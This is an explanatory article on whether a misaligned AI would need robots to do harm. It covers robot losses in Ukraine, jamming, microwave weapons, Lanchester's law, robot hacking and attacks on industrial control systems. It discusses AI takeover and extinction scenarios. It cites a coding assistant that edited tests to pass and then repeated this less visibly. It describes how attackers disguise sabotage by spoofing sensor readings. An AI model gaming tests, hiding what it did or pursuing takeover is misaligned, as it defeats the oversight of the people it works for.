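# Whether a hostile AI would need a body: robots, weapons and dependence on physical infrastructure

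## Why might the fragility of robots seem to limit a hostile AI?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers and some leaders of the largest AI companies warn that a capable enough misaligned system could take control of human society or kill everyone. One common answer is that an AI is only a program with no hands, and that if someone gave it robots, soldiers could shoot them, jam their radio links or bomb the factory that made them. How good that answer is depends on how well robots withstand weapons, what else a program can move, what hardware it runs on and who maintains that hardware.

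A "hostile" AI is one that acts against people's interests, for whatever reason. Such misalignment does not require hatred or any other feeling. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, a panellist gave an example from programming. A user asks the coding assistant Claude Code for a program that passes certain tests, and it edits the tests to make them easier to pass. When the user objects, it agrees that this was wrong, but may then do it again less visibly. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the same audience that the danger from far more capable systems is indifference, with human deaths as a side effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that dangerous behaviour does not imply malice.

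### The machinery behind the program

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with an input to compute an output. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. At one byte per number, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Running a large model takes several accelerators working together. These are specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do many multiplications at once. Companies keep thousands of them in data centres, buildings with heavy electricity supplies, cooling plant and fast network links. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, another speaker at the museum debate, put the big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $700 billion for 2026, or roughly twenty Manhattan Projects a year. So an AI does have a large physical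 side, though it consists of equipment that stays in place.

A rack of AI accelerators cannot push anything over by itself. Its signals have to reach an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical movement or change. Actuators include the motor in a robot's elbow, a valve at a waterworks and the electric lock on an office door. A robot combines sensors and actuators in one machine, but most actuators are not in robots.

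### The objection in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the objection goes like this:

1. To harm people on a large scale, an AI has to cause physical events.
2. An AI can cause physical events only through robots.
3. Armed forces can destroy robots faster than an AI can field them.
4. So armed forces would defeat a hostile AI before it did large-scale harm.

Few people state it this fully. It mostly turns up in pieces.

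The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that without human cooperation, even an AI that sought power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots* from the book. Pinker cited the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined a superintelligent program that designs a faster chip to run on. The program would still need a plant to make the chip, which takes enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and rooms with airlocks and filters. Pinker also pointed to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver.

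Other writers point to how badly robots work. In *Robot Apocalypse*, the cartoonist Randall Munroe draws on his time building robots at NASA to imagine every existing machine turning on its owners. Laboratory robots charge the door and fall over, factory arms can hurt only people within reach, and drones are dangerous only until they run out of fuel and missiles. A couple of firefighters could subdue an armed prototype in seconds. Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* advises anyone chased by a two-legged robot to go into a room and close the door. Both pieces are humorous but make a real observation about robots. However, they are more than ten years old, and Munroe assumed no technical progress. He also made an exception for nuclear weapons, because the people who turn the launch keys rely on computers for information, and the computers could give those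 people false information. Even in his scenario, then, an AI could act without using robots.

Another argument is that AI is only software. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, told the museum audience that a chatbot is essentially a mathematical equation that turns a question into an answer, and that she found it hard to see this becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term. Another panellist replied that a house cat is just biochemistry too, and harmless, but that this doesn't make tigers fake. The reply seems right on this point, since what a thing is made of doesn't settle what it can do. Rush also made a better argument, that a bigger network will not start remembering things and taking actions by itself, and that engineers would have to build extra machinery around it. But engineers do build that machinery, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same model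 carries different risks when it answers single questions than when surrounding software gives it tools, memory and the chance to keep working with less supervision.

The last version of this argument concerns computers more than robots. In Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*, the science presenter Bill Nye said that somebody is still "shoveling the coal" for these machines, and asked what happens when people unplug them. The idea is familiar enough that the broadcaster Kim Komando (2026) titled a column *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan*.

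Critics of the objection mostly dispute the word "only" in the second premise. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite two experiments from 2023: ReAct, in which a language model alternated written reasoning with actions in a test environment, and Toolformer, in which researchers trained a model to call other programs and use the results. They caution that these experiments show particular kinds of tool use under test conditions and do not show that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

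*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It argues that an AI with an internet connection could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and could pay, trick, blackmail or ask people for help, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take over robots that others had built. The supplement suggests that a superintelligent system might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, though this is conjecture about a system nobody has built. Quartz's *What we miss about AI when we're worried about killer robots* made the more modest point in 2018 that talk of killer robots draws attention away from software, and noted that people had already trained software to hack other computers on its own.

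This is enough to refute the claim that an AI can act only through robots. How much harm it could do by other means is still an open question, and each of those means needs its own evidence. Even when an AI does act through robots, shooting them helps only if somebody has noticed that there is an enemy. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. Some safeguards can work without the early steps, as when an automatic limit blocks an action that nobody has yet understood, but a soldier has to identify a target before shooting.

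### Does intelligence need a body?

"It needs a body" can mean that an AI could not become intelligent without one, that it could not act without one, or that it could not keep existing without one. People often switch between these meanings. Pinker's brain-in-a-vat argument is about whether an AI could act, while Nye's point about coal is about whether it could keep existing. Philosophers and roboticists have argued about the first claim for half a century. If a mind does need a body, a hostile AI confined to data centres would never be intelligent enough to worry about.

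When the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), researchers wrote AI programs out of explicit symbols and rules. Dreyfus argued that no set of rules could be enough for intelligence, because using a rule requires a sense of when it applies, and writing that sense down requires further rules, which have the same problem. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies with needs and practised skills. Someone who walks into a kitchen to make tea, for example, does not have to sort through every fact about the room to find the ones that matter.

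Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view by building robots. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" described mobile robots that had no central model of their surroundings. He built their control systems in layers, each linking sensors to movement fairly directly. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. Brooks also argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and a tiny fraction of that time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.

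Researchers still defend versions of this view, called embodied cognition. In New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?*, the soft-robotics researcher Cecilia Laschi gives the example of the knee, which yields on uneven ground, correcting a step without help from the brain. The same article cites Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich, who observes that brains have only ever developed inside bodies that had to survive, and Giulio Sandini of the University of Genoa, who thinks a machine needs its own experiences to develop anything like human intelligence.

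Brooks's inference suggests that machines should learn to get around competently before they learn to use language. Instead, language came first. Language models learned from text, without a body, and Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said at the museum debate that they had picked up facts, some rudimentary common sense and even some physics. He considered coding agents such as Claude Code competent research assistants. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also has no body.

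One of the panellists suggested how text can teach a model so much. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars was each night. A program that had to predict the next entry in his journal, without seeing the sky, would do best by working out how planets move. Johannes Kepler managed this from those records, though Brahe never did. Training on text therefore rewards a model for finding the structure of the world behind the text, though how much of it any given model finds has to be tested.

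Dreyfus's regress was a problem for programs that people wrote rule by rule, and nobody writes a language model that way. A defender of embodiment can still say that language models get their embodiment second-hand, from text written by people with bodies. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that an AI needs a body of its own, since the text already exists.

New Atlas also cites research from Apple in which "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did well on moderately hard problems but collapsed on harder ones. This is weak support for embodiment, because the research didn't compare the models with a system that had a body, and newer models have since replaced the ones Apple tested. Sandini's claim is about something *like human* intelligence, but a system could be quite unlike a person and still be very good at breaking into computers. *AI Risk Skepticism*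 (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a remark in which Brooks traced the worry about AI to people mistaking advances in one aspect of the field for progress towards sentient, volitional intelligence, but none of the channels above depends on sentience.

The embodied-cognition camp looks much stronger on physical work. Pinker wrote in 2018 that driving a car is an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher, and that self-driving cars were not yet ready for city streets. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, while no robot that unloads dishwashers is in comparably wide use, so his ranking has held up better than his caution about cars. The reason robots lag at such work is disputed. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and cites recent gains from training robot controllers in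 fast simulations. If so, a cleverer AI would make existing robots more capable. If Laschi is right that much of the skill lies in compliant joints and materials, someone has to redesign and build the robots' bodies, and greater intelligence alone won't do that. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the balance between them strongly affects how quickly an AI could make use of robots already in warehouses.

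### Four things "beating" an AI could mean

People who raise this objection conclude that humans would defeat a hostile AI, but don't say what outcome that would prevent. It helps to distinguish four outcomes, because each requires different physical means. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and insist that evidence for severe disruption is not evidence for any of these.

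Damage is the least demanding outcome. It covers anything from a blackout to a great many deaths, so long as society can recover. An AI needs access to something harmful only long enough to set it off, and it need not survive the result. Sienicki and Sienicki note that in a sufficiently vulnerable system, one action could start failures that continue without the AI. Destroying every robot afterwards would not undo those failures.

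Lasting control, or takeover, means control that people cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. It requires methods that keep working year after year. The vulnerability of robots to gunfire matters most if people resist, because something must then physically stop them. Very little force may be necessary if people comply, or if they have handed over so many decisions that they can no longer run things themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanent disempowerment could happen without any acute disaster, and even alongside material prosperity.

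Rob Archer (2026) points out in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* that causing human extinction, which would leave no one alive, is far harder than ending civilisation. People live on remote islands and in mountain valleys, and some would adapt after almost any disaster. An AI would need something that reached all of them, or a way to find the survivors afterwards. Hunting people down one by one would take an enormous number of robots and long supply lines, all open to attack for as long as anyone could fight back.

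Survival afterwards means that the AI keeps running once people cannot or will not look after it. This takes electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, so Naam's chip factory and Nye's coal are both relevant here. How long the existing machines would last without human upkeep is an empirical question. Munroe points out that machines whose only goal is to destroy people can use nuclear weapons, but machines hoping to replace people cannot, because the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion wrecks computers too. An AI that still depended on human labour would have a strong reason to keep people alive, but only if its goals required it to go on existing.

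## How well do robots survive existing weapons?

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of the claim that armed forces could destroy robots faster than an AI could field them. Russia and Ukraine both use uncrewed ground vehicles, which are land robots on wheels or tracks, and both have a lot of practice destroying them. People steer almost all of these robots, so the war is evidence of how long such machines last under fire, but not of how a hostile AI would use them.

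### The parts that fail

Batteries limit how far a ground robot can go and how long it can wait. The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore doubled the range of its TerMIT robot from 20 to 40 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company Tencore has delivered over 2,000 ground drones to troops* (2025). The BBC's *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops* describes how crews still carry such robots part of the way in a van to save charge. A running robot also gives off heat, which shows up bright red on surveillance equipment in cold weather, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*.

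Mines and rough ground mostly disable wheels, tracks and joints. Gunfire and explosive drones can break anything on the outside, and if the robot's armour is thin, they also reach the battery and electronics. Cameras fail even without enemy action, and on one Ukrainian evacuation the wounded passengers had to clear mud and ice off the robot's camera. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, the retired US Marine Jorge Rivero recalls driving a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He spent nearly forty minutes inching it down a shallow ravine, stopping every few metres to compare four grainy views, none of which clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit.

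Jamming drowns out the operator's radio signal with noise. High-power microwaves can disrupt or burn out the processor and other circuits. A laser heats one spot until it ruins a camera or burns through a casing.

Humanoid robots have the same weak parts plus many more joints, and they have to keep their balance. The Chinese company Unitree lists about two hours of battery life for its 35-kilogram G1, whose arms can each lift two or three kilograms. Apptronik, an American company, lists four hours per battery and a 25-kilogram load for its Apollo. These are manufacturers' figures, not measurements from combat. Ukraine's supply robots carry 200 to 600 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*.

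Military trials of humanoids have barely begun. The American start-up Foundation said in early 2026 that it had sent two to Ukraine for evaluation. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that most ground robots still have wheels or tracks because these are mechanically simple and cheap, and spare parts are easy to get. But human infantry can still climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop these robots.

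### How long robots last in Ukraine

Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to Modern War Institute. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the defence ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 others that year. Completed missions rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs.

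Many of Ukraine's ground robots don't last long. An officer of Ukraine's 7th Corps told the BBC in November 2025 that on average only one in three reached Pokrovsk, an eastern city that Russian forces were trying to cut off. The Insider reports that a supply robot near the city lasts two sorties on average. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites another Ukrainian officer, who said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites Tencore's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

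These figures come from hard-fought parts of the front or from bad conditions. Across the whole country, the ministry counted about 102,000 missions between January and 20 August 2026, or four to five for each robot it contracted for in that time. This ratio is only a rough guide to how long a robot lasts, because some of those robots had not arrived and older ones were still running. The count also leaves out failed missions, since units log successful ones to earn points towards new equipment.

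Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian robots, according to the Modern War Institute. Bidochko attributes losses to first-person-view (FPV) drones, mines, small-arms fire, lost communications and difficult terrain. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, usually to crash an explosive charge into a target.

A single hit doesn't always disable a robot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026) describes one that took a direct hit and still evacuated two wounded soldiers. Another was sent to rescue a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. Six robots had already been lost in earlier attempts. This one hit a mine and drove 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel, and the soldier survived in its armoured capsule. In RFE/RL's *Robot Soldiers*, a battalion commander says that some robots are lost almost as soon as they arrive,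 while others last for hundreds of kilometres.

Some of the losses are avoidable. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* describes operators who drove the same supply route for half a year, making them easy for Russian drone pilots to find. A robot manufacturer's finance director added that drone pilots train on simulators but ground-robot operators have nothing similar. Better training could raise survival rates without changing the machines.

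The best-known case of endurance is a robot with a heavy machine gun that held a position for 45 days in late 2025. Kyiv Post reports that it did this on its own, but two other accounts describe regular human support. Kirichenko (2026) says in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The Insider reports that operators sent it out each morning to cover a village crossroads and brought it back each evening.

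Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, and in an interview he compared them to tanks without infantry (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, 2026). This weakness would make it harder for an AI to keep lasting control over people who resisted. Robots don't need to survive as long to do damage. Ukrainian units already send robots loaded with explosives on one-way trips, and these only have to last until they reach their targets.

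### Soldiers and trucks are fragile too

Robot losses mean little without a comparison. In LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and late November 2026, and that Ukrainian forces killed or badly wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers. These totals don't show whether robots or soldiers are more fragile, because far more soldiers than robots were at the front.

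Both totals are also one side's claims, although the ministry says it has video of every robot strike. The websites Oryx and Válka.online, which count only losses visible in published photographs and videos, had counted just 71 lost Russian ground robots by 1 April 2026, along with 207 Ukrainian ones.

A more useful test is to compare robots with whatever else could do the same job. Soldiers told Kyiv Post that supply trucks cannot survive near the front, because drones spot them in the open and artillery or more drones then hit them. A medic added that robots are smaller and quieter than cars and raise less dust. At Pokrovsk, robots carried about 90% of supplies even though two in three failed to get through, because sending an armoured vehicle meant almost certain death for its crew. Almost anything that moves near this front is in danger, so the reply that soldiers are fragile too is a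 good one. Robots may well be harder to hit than the vehicles they replaced.

Fragile robots can evidently do great damage if there are enough of them. The drones doing much of the damage in Ukraine are flimsy, and an FPV drone that hits its target usually destroys itself. But by 2025 Ukraine had more than 500 companies making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) that drones account for more than 90% of the enemy targets Ukrainian forces hit.

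Armies also give robots the most exposed jobs because they would rather lose a robot than a soldier. Jack Watling, another analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, explains in Defense One (2025) that Ukrainian forces prefer to mount weapons for sustained fire on ground robots, because anything firing them from outside a prepared position is open to attack. If the robot is destroyed, its operator survives. An AI controlling the robot from a data centre would be just as safe from that attack, but it would need a replacement robot, and Ukraine gets its robots from more than 280 companies that employ people.

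### Jamming and onboard autonomy

Most ground robots need a continuous link to an operator. Bidochko writes that many early models had a control range of two to five kilometres, whereas supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the area that drones can reach. The robots travel at no more than about 15 kilometres an hour, so one mission can need hours of uninterrupted control. Crews switch between radio, Starlink satellites, fibre-optic cable and relays on aircraft. Jamming can break a radio link. Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but shrapnel or rough ground can cut it, and its length limits the robot's range.

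An enemy can disable a robot by cutting its control signal, although both the BBC and Kirichenko note that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. Russian units lost much of their satellite control of robots in February 2026, when a block on unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine took effect. Most went back to radio, and their robots regularly lost signal in low-lying ground, according to The Insider. Russia has since fielded jammers against the frequencies that Ukrainian terminals use.

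Robots with enough onboard software may not need a communications link, but few have that software at present. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most so-called autonomous systems follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions.

Automated aiming has advanced further than automated driving. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which software on uncrewed platforms recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. Once the software has locked on, a drone can in principle finish its attack even if jamming cuts off the pilot. Driving over broken ground takes a great deal of computing. RAND points out that a robot must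 either carry the computer, which makes it more expensive and complicated, or depend on a remote one, which again requires a link that can be jammed.

A hostile AI would face the same choice between controlling robots remotely and running a model on board. It could do without human operators, which is an advantage because each additional drone today generally needs another person. But a large model in a data centre would still have to send its commands by radio, satellite or cable. A smaller model on the robot could keep working without a link, but it would have less computing power and would drain the battery somewhat faster. Ukrainian developers are already working on navigation without GPS and on robots that continue or return after losing contact. Jamming will probably become less effective as that work succeeds, so it would be unwise to rest the whole objection on jamming.

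### Microwave and laser weapons

Autonomy does not protect a robot from a high-power microwave weapon. The weapon sends out a burst of radio energy that drives unwanted currents through a machine's wiring and chips, whether or not a person is controlling the machine. Metal shielding helps, but antennas and sensors need openings in it. Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2018), in *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report*, attribute renewed concern about electromagnetic threats partly to the sensitive electronics in most modern hardware. They were referring to solar storms and the pulse from a nuclear explosion, which can affect a far larger area than a microwave weapon.

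Most published tests have been against small aircraft. The American company Epirus said that its Leonidas microwave weapon brought down all 61 drones in a demonstration in Indiana in August 2025, including 49 at once. Britain's defence ministry said in April 2025 that a British radio-frequency weapon had defeated more than 100 drones in a series of trials. The ministry put the weapon's range at up to one kilometre and its cost at about ten pence a shot. In November 2025 the ministry said that DragonFire, a British laser, had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour, for about £10 a shot.

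These results look bad for swarms of cheap drones, but they were reported by the weapons' makers and buyers, and the tests took place on ranges. In combat, an enemy could add shielding, attack from several directions or destroy the weapon first. The price per shot also excludes the price of the weapon. Microwave weapons reach about a kilometre, so they suit defending a base or a power station, and covering a country would take an enormous number of them. A laser can hit only one target at a time, and fog, rain or smoke weakens its beam.

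### Can numbers make up for fragility?

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester offered a way to calculate this in his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*. Suppose *R* robots fight *S* soldiers. Each robot puts soldiers out of action at a rate *a*, and each soldier destroys robots at a rate *b*. Losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dR/dt = −bS  
dS/dt = −aR

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dR/dS = bS/aR, which rearranges to aR dR = bS dS. Integrating shows that aR² − bS² stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when aR² = bS², so a side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

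This law squares the size of each force because a larger force shoots more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force of 1,000 robots would be evenly matched against 1,000 equally effective soldiers. If the robots were four times as easy to destroy, *b* would be four times as large, and the soldiers would win with about 866 left. Doubling the number of robots to 2,000 would make the fight even again, because R² would also be four times as large. With 3,000, the robots would win with about 2,236 left.

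Lanchester assumed that everyone is in range of everyone else, that all fire is aimed, and that shooters switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the last. A microwave weapon doesn't fit the assumption of aimed fire, because its beam covers an area and a denser swarm puts more drones inside it. Robot losses then depend on the number of robots as well as the number of weapons, so the first equation becomes dR/dt = −bRS. If the robots still aim their own fire, aR − bS²/2 stays constant. The robots' strength now grows only in proportion to their number, and robots that are four times as easy to destroy need four times the numbers to compensate. The robots could avoid some of these losses by spreading out, but then fewer of them would be in range to shoot.

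Ground robots in Ukraine seldom fight the kind of battle Lanchester described, because most of their missions are not combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat, according to Bidochko. An officer in Ukraine's army command told The Insider that, across all ground-robot missions, 47% are supply and evacuation, about 25% are engineering, and the rest are combat and special tasks. A supply robot cannot hit a pilot attacking it from kilometres away, and a second supply robot on the same road may only give that pilot another target.

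People also tend to stop fighting long before all of them are dead. In the Kharkiv region in summer 2025, an explosive robot blew up the entrance to a Russian shelter. As a second robot approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender, and aerial drones escorted two of them to Ukrainian lines. The square law doesn't account for fear and surrender, which could help a robot force, or for repairs and supplies, which the force would need.

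### What each loss costs

A basic ground robot costs around $22,000, according to Kyiv Post, while TechRadar gives an average of $30,000, or $50,000 with a machine gun. FPV drones commonly cost a few hundred dollars. An attacker who uses ten $500 drones to destroy a $30,000 robot spends $5,000, a sixth of what the robot cost.

But a robot may do something valuable before it is destroyed. One Termit laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before a barrage of FPV drones destroyed it, according to Tencore's chief executive. At Pokrovsk, if every robot that failed to arrive was a total loss, two were lost for each 200-kilogram load that got through, at a cost of about $44,000. That is worth paying to deliver water and ammunition only if the alternative is sending people. Ukraine pays around $340,000 in compensation for each soldier killed, which The Insider equates to buying and deploying about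 35 robots. That implies under $10,000 per robot, well below the other prices, but on any of these figures a robot costs far less than the compensation for a soldier's death.

Russian commanders often make the opposite choice. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone development centre, complained that they are afraid to lose expensive robots and find it easier to risk a soldier's life. So whether a robot is expendable depends partly on its price and partly on how much its owner values human life.

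An AI would have no soldiers to save, so Ukraine's main reason for accepting these losses wouldn't apply to it. It would have to compare the cost of replacing a robot with the harm the robot did before it was destroyed. Cheap explosive drones would usually do more harm for the money than expensive ground robots, and far more than humanoids. Armour is a doubtful investment for the same reason. Bidochko notes that it adds weight, heat and cost, and that Ukraine has largely accepted higher losses in exchange for mobile robots that are quick to replace. Under the square law, robots at half the price give the same strength for the money even if they are four times as easy to destroy.

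### Robots in homes and streets

An army can shell robots in an empty field, but shelling robots in flats and hospital wards would also kill the people around them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a safety laboratory for robots and other physical AI, observe that shutting down a fleet may require someone to go to many separate warehouses, hospitals and homes. Until then, the robots could keep operating.

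This reply seems right about bombs and artillery, but people at home could lock a door, switch off the charger or knock the robot over. A humanoid with a two-hour battery would soon stop if it couldn't recharge. The greater danger is surprise, since a robot that people trust is already close to them, and many robots could act in the same minute. An AI could do damage this way, but to keep control, it would need the robots to keep charging after people realised what was happening. The threat is small for now because few homes have a robot stronger than a vacuum cleaner.

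An AI might not have to build or buy these robots, since it could hack them. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that gave a nearby attacker full control. An infected robot could then automatically find and infect others within Bluetooth range.

Defenders could exploit the same flaws to disable robots that an AI had taken over. In principle, they might not even need a computer, because misleading signs could confuse a hostile robot. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags got past the language-based safety mechanisms of robots that interpret what they see. But whoever takes control of a robot first has an advantage, because full control usually includes the power to change its software and shut others out.

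A permanent network connection involves a similar trade-off. It lets the manufacturer repair flaws and stop a whole fleet at once, but it also gives an intruder a possible way into every robot. Without the connection, an intruder has to find another way in, but anyone who wants to stop the robots has to switch off each one in person.

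## What damage can software do through machines that are already connected?

Many waterworks, power stations and supermarket freezers allow remote access, which involves the same trade-off as it does for networked robots. These systems already have pumps, valves and a power supply, so an intruder doesn't have to build anything. Weapons are little help against an intruder in the software, since an army would have to attack its own country's infrastructure.

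### How a control loop works

An industrial control system consists of the computers, sensors and actuators that run a plant, pipeline or power grid. It works in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller, usually a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a pump. The pump changes the level, and the sensor measures it again. Operators monitor many of these loops from a control room, using supervisory software (SCADA) that displays the readings and passes on their commands.

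An intruder can send a false command to start the pump at the wrong time. A false reading does harm less directly, by causing a working controller to do the wrong thing. Suppose the controller fills a 4-metre-deep tank until the sensor reads 3 metres, but the sensor reads 1.2 metres too low. The controller won't stop until the true level is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 metres, so the tank overflows. When it starts to overflow, the control room screen shows 2.8 metres, and an operator who trusts the screen sees nothing wrong.

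The energy that damages a plant is already in it, as pressure, heat or tonnes of spinning steel, so the control signal that triggers the damage needs almost no energy. A turbine or compressor is safe only within certain limits of speed, temperature and pressure, and a controller that can keep it within those limits can often push it past them.

### What past attacks broke

In the 2007 Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory, American engineers used software to disconnect a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator from the grid and reconnect it when the two were out of step. Each reconnection wrenched the shaft. Parts flew off, and within about three minutes, including pauses for inspection, the generator was smoking and unusable. Damage like that requires major repair or replacement. The engineers had full access to the generator and knew exactly how it worked, so the test shows what a false command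 can do, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to gain access.

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. The centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed. Gupta's *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters* describes how the attackers, reportedly the United States and Israel, infected five of the plant's suppliers, and the software then entered Natanz on flash drives. It recorded normal readings for days, then altered valve pressures and centrifuge speeds while replaying the recording to the control room. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran went on enriching uranium, and estimates of the delay range from months to years. The New York Times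 reported in 2011 that Israel had rehearsed the attack on centrifuges of the same type, which few attackers could do.

The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 cut off electricity without damaging much equipment. Intruders took over control-room computers at three electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* attributes the attack to Russia and puts the number of people affected at 250,000. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The intruders had also disabled communications equipment, and the distributors had to operate some breakers manually for more than two months. A 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the electricity industry's E-ISAC found that the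 intruders had been inside the networks for at least six months.

The Triton attack in 2017 was potentially much more dangerous. Many plants have a separate safety system that shuts everything down if the pressure or temperature goes too high. At a Saudi petrochemical plant, intruders reached the controllers of that system and tried to load their own code. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed. FireEye, the security company that investigated, did not name the plant or say how long it was shut down. MIT Technology Review later reported that the intruders had probably been in the company's office network since 2014. If they had disabled the safety system, a later false command might have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Neither happened, so Triton is good evidence that intruders can reach a plant's safety controllers, but it doesn't show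 how many people such an attack could kill.

The best-documented case from 2025 and 2026 is a set of attacks on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes damage to control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The grid operator lost remote control of the farms, but they kept generating electricity. Intruders also had months of access to a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked their attempt to wipe its computers.

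A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. After about eleven days of preparation, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system and locked the controllers with a password, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Operators reset the controllers and loaded backups, and customers didn't lose heat or electricity. The staff at first blamed contractors doing maintenance that day. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of the other attacks.

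The French case probably caused the most physical loss. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops and other sites in October 2026 and raised the temperature overnight. Some units went above 50°C, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*, and food losses ran to tens of millions of euros. Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice care au provocat incendii* adds that there were at least 15 fires. The attackers worked remotely and also hit several small hydroelectric plants, where French authorities described the effects as moderate. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on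 refrigerators in France* (2026).

The unit probably had some practice already. French investigators link it to a group calling itself Cyber Isnaad Front, which the security company Profero blames for an attack on an Israeli food producer earlier in 2026. In that attack, false valve commands flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals.

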